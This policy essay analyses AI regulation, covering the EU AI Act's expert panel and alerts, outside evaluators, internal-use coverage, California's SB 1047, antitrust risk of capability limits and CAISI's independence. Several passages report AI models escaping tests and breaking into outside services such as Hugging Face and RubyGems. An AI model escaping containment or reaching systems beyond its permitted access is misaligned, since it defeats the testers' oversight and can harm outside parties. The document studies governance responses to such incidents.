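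Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could use its full powers to enforce them. The Commission planned to rely on the panel's warnings during that year, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. It took applications from June to September 2025 but didn't appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The panel therefore existed for only the last two months before full enforcement began.

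### Sixty members and their outside ties

The panel has 60 members, the most its rules allow, and they serve two-year terms that the European Commission can renew. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Each EU member state and each of the other three countries should have one to three members if enough qualified people apply.

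The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 49 members from those countries and 11 from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage. Only two members are American, although most frontier developers are American. Spreading the seats may help smaller countries trust the panel, but it leaves at most 12 places for experts from the rest of the world.

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also publish a declaration of their interests, including relevant facts about close family. The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to a task the AI Office requests, but it covers only expenses for a member who prepares a warning on her own initiative.

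These rules mainly restrict current, direct ties. Brundage could join despite having worked at OpenAI, because the regulation sets no waiting period. It doesn't expressly ban members from owning shares in AI companies, though they would have to declare them. It also has no specific rule on contracts held by a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation that has tested models for OpenAI. Such experience is useful on the panel, and the Commission can keep a member with a conflict off a particular task. But the whole panel votes on warnings, and the regulation leaves the details of voting to the panel's own rules of procedure.

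The United Nations has also had a dispute over conflicts of interest on an expert panel. The 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, but the resolution that created the panel doesn't expressly bar people who work for AI companies. Disclosure may be enough for the UN panel, because it assesses research and doesn't inspect companies. If a member slanted the assessment in a company's favour, other scientists could check it against the published studies. The EU has good reason to be stricter, because a member of its panel might read a developer's confidential records, and few outsiders could check her conclusions.

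### How a qualified alert works

The AI Act calls the panel's formal warning a "qualified alert". Members can start preparing one without waiting for the Commission to ask. Article 90 allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the Act's strictest category, models with systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in that category.

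The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. A majority of all 60 members, or at least 31, must approve it. The panel then sends it to the AI Office through a secure channel.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do once the alert is complete, and officials can ask for more information. If they want to act, they must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. They can then seek documents from the developer, evaluate the model or ask for changes, and three panel members will advise them. If they decide not to act, they close the alert, and the regulation doesn't expressly require them to explain why.

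An alert guarantees that officials will consider the panel's evidence, but the Commission makes every decision that affects the company. The Commission also chooses the panel's members and appoints its chair, although the members recommend a candidate.

The panel's limited access to information may be a bigger weakness. It can't demand a company's records itself, but the member leading a task, known as the rapporteur, can ask the Commission to request them if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then has two weeks to judge whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the company's reply. Since an alert needs 31 votes, at least 28 of the members voting for it would not have seen those records. The Commission also appoints the rapporteur, so members working on their own initiative may need its help before they can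 request records.

The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts yet. The Commission's page about it, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none, though it records a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. An alert about the 2026 break-ins would have added little by then, because the companies had disclosed them and the Commission was already asking questions. Alerts would be most useful for dangers that officials had missed, but the panel would have to discover those through public information, whistleblowers or its members' own research.

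The panel may prove more useful as a source of skilled help. The Commission can appoint a member to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could give that expert much better access than when preparing an alert. The AI Office could use the help. In June 2026, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

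The EU also expects developers to bring in their own outside evaluators. The AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do so. Independent experts drafted the Code. Companies sign it voluntarily and can show that they comply with the Act by following it.

Under the Code's safety chapter, qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what they should have access to: the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. This is close to the white-box access that most outside evaluators have lacked.

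The Code excuses a company from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the company has already shown that its model is comparably safe to another model. This makes sense for a minor update to a model that outsiders have tested, but the company makes the comparison itself. The second is when the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so this could happen often, and a company could make it more likely by starting its search late or offering poor terms.

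In another part of the Code, signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company decides what is acceptable, as it does under its own safety framework.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies to only a few of them, because most don't build systemic-risk models. xAI signed the safety chapter but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

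Meta declined to sign the code of practice, and leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. They must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe, but they have to prove their compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That gives companies a reason to sign, but the public would be worse off if officials checked less carefully whether signatories kept their promises.

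### Whether the law covers testing and internal use

The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

The Commission takes a broad view of its powers. It told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). A company can't properly assess the risks of a model it plans to sell if it starts on release day, so this view is easier to defend for those models than for a prototype that will never go on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, described the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product reaches the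 market.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that OpenAI's internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. She argues that the EU AI Act may still cover models that a company uses only in-house.

Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The paper starts from the Act's distinction between a model and a system, which combines a model with other software. A company can put a system into service by giving it to its own staff. Under the Act's introductory text, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into such a system. Engineers nearly always use a model with tools and permissions attached, so the Act could cover a model even if no customer ever uses it.

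Under the same introductory text, developers' duties don't apply to a model used for purely internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The duties would probably still apply to an agent that writes the code for a company's main product, but not to one that plans the canteen menu. The Act also refers to a company's own use "in the Union", which may leave out much of the leading developers' internal use because they do most of their work in America. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff used the system or its output. A developer could respond by keeping its most sensitive models away from its European offices.

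The exemption for scientific research covers only models whose sole purpose is science. Research aimed at a product doesn't qualify, but the Act doesn't define the difference. Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, while one that improved a company's training methods would not. Pistillo concedes that size is an imperfect test, since some scientific research, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous.

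The legal position seems to depend on what the company is doing:

| Situation | How the AI Act seems to apply |
|---|---|
| Testing a model already on sale in the EU | The developer's duties continue, so this is the Commission's strongest case |
| Testing a model before its planned release | The Commission says the duties apply, but the testing exemption points the other way |
| Using an unreleased model for everyday work | Covered on Pistillo's reading, at least if the use is in Europe |
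| Testing a prototype that will never be released | The Commission's weakest case |
| Using a model built only for scientific research | Exempt |

If this is right, the Act might apply to engineers who start using an untested coding agent, but not to a later test of the same model's hacking ability. That would be strange, because the test can be the more dangerous of the two.

### The planned investigations

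The Commission may soon test its interpretation. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave it documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called the cases the first real test of the rules.

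Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December, and they could be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. People familiar with the plan said that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then challenge the company's risk assessment without claiming that the test was illegal. But lawyers who think the research exemption covers the tests could argue that it covers the risk assessment too.

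The duty to report serious incidents raises a similar problem. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the Scientific Panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but companies may not have to report future ones. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged another case, in May, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software. OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. Missing reports also weaken the panel, because its members can't issue alerts about incidents they don't know about.

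Even if the Commission wins the argument about testing, its strongest remedies may not help. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market, but this has no effect on a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators specify which precautions they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem. That would be more useful than a recall because it would change how the company runs its next test.

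Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. A formal investigation would at least show whether it has those powers. If the Commission lost, legislators could amend the Act to cover dangerous internal tests explicitly, much as California's law already mentions internal use.

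## Arguments against letting outsiders dictate company decisions

The AI Act lets European officials demand changes to a dangerous model before it has hurt anyone. In 2024, several American developers and investors opposed a weaker version of that power in SB 1047, a bill before the California legislature. Their letters contain most of the serious arguments against outside control.

### The fight over SB 1047

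The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. According to a California State Assembly committee summary, a developer would have had to set up safety procedures before training a model, then assess its risks, with outside auditors checking the work, before using or releasing it. An early version would also have created a state agency to define standards and let the state sue for large penalties over inadequate precautions, even if no harm had occurred.

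Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that such a new field needed "iteration and experimentation, not prescriptive enforcement". It argued that the state might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe and could lock the industry into poor practices. Anthropic's own experience supported this, since its leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

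Anthropic preferred deterrence. Each company would design and publish its own safety protocol, and the state would punish companies that lied about theirs. If a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability for the damage.

Deterrence works poorly when the damage is more than a company can pay. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster by two percentage points. The precaution would save society $10 billion on average, but it would save a company with only $50 billion to lose just $1 billion, so the company would have no financial reason to take it.

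Legislators then dropped the new agency and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It pointed out that developers would have to undergo audits but wouldn't have to adopt the auditors' recommendations. By then, the bill gave outsiders little power over company decisions beyond the attorney general's right to seek a court order.

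OpenAI (2024) opposed California's AI bill because it wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". It argued that federal agencies knew more about national security and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. State Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter didn't criticise a single provision, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He was nearly right, since OpenAI mostly objected to who would enforce the bill.

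The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, objected to any regulation of AI development. It argued that American technology law usually starts to apply when a product reaches consumers, and that the freedom to experiment before then had helped make the country successful.

Supporters of the bill thought its opponents were exaggerating. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum". They noted that it required no licence or government permission to train a model and relied on companies' own assessments of risk.

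Newsom vetoed the bill in September, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

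In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to help determine which developers it covers but doesn't require audits. Anthropic endorsed that law because it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill.

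In an August 2024 letter, Anthropic wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, and gave aerospace as an example of an industry mature enough for them. Amodei proposed regulating AI much like aircraft 22 months later. But Anthropic's position may have changed less than this suggests. In a July 2024 letter, it proposed letting the state act before harm occurred only over missing, unimplemented or misrepresented protocols, or over "imminent, catastrophic risks". The draft bill that leaked in October 2026 used a similar test for blocking a model.

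OpenAI now has its own federal plan, under which outside evaluators couldn't block a release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give more money and support to CAISI, the federal AI testing centre.

### Insiders' knowledge and ageing rules

A developer's engineers have watched earlier models fail and know which test results look strange. Anthropic warned in its July letter that state officials would lack "firsthand experience developing frontier models". Outsiders will struggle to catch up because nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). A panel that misunderstood a model could make a company replace a safeguard that works with one that doesn't.

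But knowledge does the public little good if a company has no reason to act on it. In the same letter, Anthropic conceded that the private sector lacks "adequate incentives" to manage catastrophic risks. Some employees also disagree with their companies. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting SB 1047 and calling it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test for severe harms.

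ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have government write safety standards with "real input" from developers. That seems fair. Developers' inside knowledge is a good reason to let them choose the technical method, but it gives them little claim to decide how much danger everyone else should accept. That knowledge is an even weaker argument against outside checks on their work, since METR found mistakes in Anthropic's evidence despite knowing much less about the company's models.

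Andreessen Horowitz argued that any fixed rule would become outdated. It compared SB 1047's thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to smartphones. The firm cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that only the leading company crosses today would soon cover many others.

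Officials could update the threshold, but Andreessen Horowitz objected to that too, because it gave an agency "unchecked discretion". Both complaints are reasonable, and no law can fully satisfy them. ARI's compromise would make the regulator revise its standards on a fixed cycle and let the whole law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

ARI would also forbid any revision that lowered the public's margin of safety. This would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules, but it could also keep rules in place that were based on an early overestimate of the danger. The genetic engineering committee loosened its rules when experiments turned out safer than scientists had feared. An AI regulator should be able to do the same if the evidence is good enough.

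### One standard and one mistake

If every company follows the same expert advice, a mistake in that advice can affect the whole industry. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, inspectors and managers both misunderstood the danger of boric acid. Companies that work out their own methods may make more mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one.

Suppose five developers each design their own safeguard, and each design has an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one design is seriously flawed is about 41%. If experts gave all five developers the same design, with a 4% chance of a serious flaw, that chance would fall to 4%, but any such flaw would affect all five at once.

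A design shared by all five companies is worse than a variety of designs if society can cope with one failure but not with five at once. The shared design is better when a single failure could cause a catastrophe, because variety among the other four companies wouldn't help. Many of the worst dangers from AI seem to be of this second kind. Experts could also keep some of the variety by requiring a minimum level of protection and letting companies add their own safeguards.

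### Responsibility, competition and democracy

Divided authority can also leave nobody clearly responsible. A company may relax because an outsider has approved its plan, while the outsider assumes the company has checked the details. Boeing and the FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX. A law can reduce this risk by keeping the developer fully liable even when someone else approved the plan. But that would be unfair if a panel had ordered a particular design against the company's advice. A panel that makes decisions should therefore have to record its reasons and accept some of the responsibility.

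Rules also tend to cost small companies more in proportion to their size. Andreessen Horowitz warned that big software companies have "armies of lawyers" and start-ups don't. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 10% for one earning $50 million. Bengio and colleagues replied that SB 1047 covered only models too expensive for all but the largest start-ups. A size threshold like this solves most of the cost problem, but it doesn't prevent rules that favour one company's technology.

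Another objection is that nobody elected the experts. How much risk of disaster to accept in return for faster medical research is a question of values, and a computer scientist's answer has no special authority. Voters also can't remove an expert whose answer they dislike. However, the executives who make these choices now are unelected too. Legislators could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave experts to measure it. ARI would let private verifiers check whether a developer follows its framework, but not decide whether the framework is good enough.

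Defenders of company control can also argue that directors are accountable for their decisions. Shareholders can replace or sue them, while members of an outside panel may lose nothing if they order a disastrous delay. However, directors are accountable mainly to shareholders, and an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.

Directors also have a legal reason to welcome outside checks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board made no effort to set up a system to monitor food safety. An AI company's directors would be better able to defend against such a suit if they had commissioned independent reviews and acted on them.

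### Objections to being checked

An auditor who can only report her findings doesn't take decisions away from directors or force a bad method on engineers. Most of the arguments above are therefore much weaker against her, but some objections apply to auditing too. Andreessen Horowitz complained that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety, and that SB 1047 didn't protect confidential material in their reports. It feared that a competitor could obtain trade secrets with a simple public records request.

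Those are good reasons to write better audit laws. Illinois, for instance, lets companies redact trade secrets. The lack of standard measures is harder to fix, and it makes Newsom's worry about false security more serious for audits than for his original target. Readers may take "passed its audit" to mean a model is safe, so auditors should state prominently what they didn't examine.

### When rivals write the standard

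American antitrust law lets competitors write technical standards together, but two Supreme Court cases show how they can abuse this freedom.

In the early 1970s a small company called Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its dominant rival was vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the society's boiler safety code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply that made them sound unsafe. The rival's salesmen then used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

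In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on one of the society's committees had misused its safety code to hurt a competitor of one volunteer's employer. The U.S. Supreme Court held the society liable because it had let the volunteers act in its name, even though it gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wires in its model electrical code, which many governments adopted as law. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and the proposal lost by four votes. The steel producers argued that they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. The court disagreed, because they had rigged the vote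 of a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

Both rulings left standards legal, but they give an AI standards body good reason to be careful. If a committee that included a Google engineer dishonestly declared a rival's model unsafe, the whole body might have to pay triple damages. It could protect itself by keeping developers' staff out of decisions about particular models and giving independent members most of the votes.

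### The proposal to limit AI's abilities

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on the limits and to have adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

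OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures on pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to collaborate. But he warned that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't capture the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning, and their models could keep getting more capable without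 crossing the limit.

Kaplan's point also matters for antitrust law. A perplexity limit would hurt a company that is good at the first stage of training more than one that is good at reinforcement learning. If developers voted on which measure to limit, each would be tempted to vote for the one that restrained its rivals most, as the steel producers did with plastic pipes.

A limit on what AI systems can do would carry more antitrust risk than an ordinary safety standard, even if the vote on it were fair, because the companies would be agreeing to withhold better products. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that defence because Congress had already chosen competition. AI developers could argue that their limit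 would regulate a dangerous feature rather than prices, but they couldn't count on winning.

The antitrust risk comes from agreements between companies, so a developer may hold back its own models whenever it likes. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers could each adopt common limits individually. This is legally safer than a joint promise, though a court might still infer an agreement if each company acted only after the others gave assurances.

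Sharing data can also count as evidence that companies are coordinating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Publishing such figures is at least safer than giving them to rivals privately.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September over an alleged agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they pointed to the day when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed with him. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Amodei had written that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI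 would not wait for one, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Praising an essay falls far short of making an agreement, but Altman's remark made his lawyers' job harder.

The companies could ask Congress for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose one and dismiss the request as a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors about an exemption and offered them the argument that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. Even if it can, a developer might learn whether its own agreement qualified only after years of litigation.

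The legislators behind the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have called for an independently verified agreement to pace development, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Their support is politically useful, but it doesn't protect the companies from federal antitrust law. The companies would be much safer jointly asking Congress to limit them all, because the law protects lobbying even when it is meant to hurt a competitor.

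### Government power in private hands

If the US government makes an expert body's decisions compulsory, the arrangement has to satisfy the Constitution. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with miners' representatives, set working hours and wages for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules had interests opposed to those of their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law that let coal producers propose prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change.

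A legal dispute over horseracing tested how much government supervision a private rule-making body needs. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in November 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could do little to change the Authority's rules. The following month, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them.

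Two other appeals courts then upheld the amended law. In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the new arrangement for writing rules but objected to the one for enforcement, because the private body could investigate people and bring cases without enough government control. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the appeals courts to reconsider. It had just decided, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, that a private company could help calculate telephone charges because a government agency made the final decision.

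*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* raised a similar problem in finance, after FINRA tried to expel the brokerage firm Alpine through a fast procedure. In November 2024 an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine before the Securities and Exchange Commission had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion might destroy the firm before anyone in government had looked at the case. The court didn't decide whether the rest of FINRA's arrangement was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

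Under these cases, a private body of AI experts could still draft rules, inspect developers and recommend penalties, as long as an agency could change the rules and review serious penalties before they took effect. A private panel with the legal power to suspend a model immediately would be much more vulnerable to a lawsuit. If a model must be stopped within hours, the law should let an official order the suspension on the panel's advice, as the FRONTIER Act does with the commerce secretary and verifiers.

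The restriction doesn't apply to a company that voluntarily gives a panel power over its decisions. Anthropic or OpenAI could already sign a contract letting outsiders delay a release.

### Compelled reports and trade secrets

Companies can also challenge disclosure rules as compelled speech. The government has fairly wide freedom to require factual statements in commercial advertising, but less freedom to make a company express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. An AI law would be easier to defend if it required a company to report how many times agents had escaped from tests than if it required the company to say whether its product threatened humanity. Letting an inspector read existing records is legally safer still, because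 the company doesn't have to say anything.

Trade secrets are property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay for revealing them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that publishing safety data a pesticide maker had given to federal regulators could be a taking of property if the government had promised to keep the data secret. The company had no such claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. An AI law should therefore specify from the start what reviewers may see and what they may publish.

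### The president's objection to an AI agency

All these legal rules favour giving the final decision to a government agency, but someone has to control the agency. In September 2026 President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, read the post as a warning. He argues that since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a new AI regulator would answer to the White House, as every other federal agency except the Federal Reserve does.

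Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would instead have an independent board write safety standards and auditors check whether developers meet them. His model is international accounting. Accountants' professional bodies set up a standards committee in 1973, which was somewhat insular for years. In 2001, after pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a new board replaced it. The members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments, but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

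An independent board would make it harder for a president or a company to rewrite a safety test for convenience. But accounting standards matter because governments make companies follow them, and a president who controls the agency that enforces an AI standard can still have it ignore violations or stop recognising the standard.

Recent events at CAISI show why Gadinis is worried. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC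 News reported.

The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had begun asking why. Critics feared the White House would alter or bury findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs money, since its $10 million yearly budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

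A bigger budget wouldn't reassure the public if the centre's staff couldn't publish a bad result. Congress may be unable to stop a president from firing the centre's director, but it could require the centre to publish its test results by a fixed date, with redactions only for security and trade secrets.
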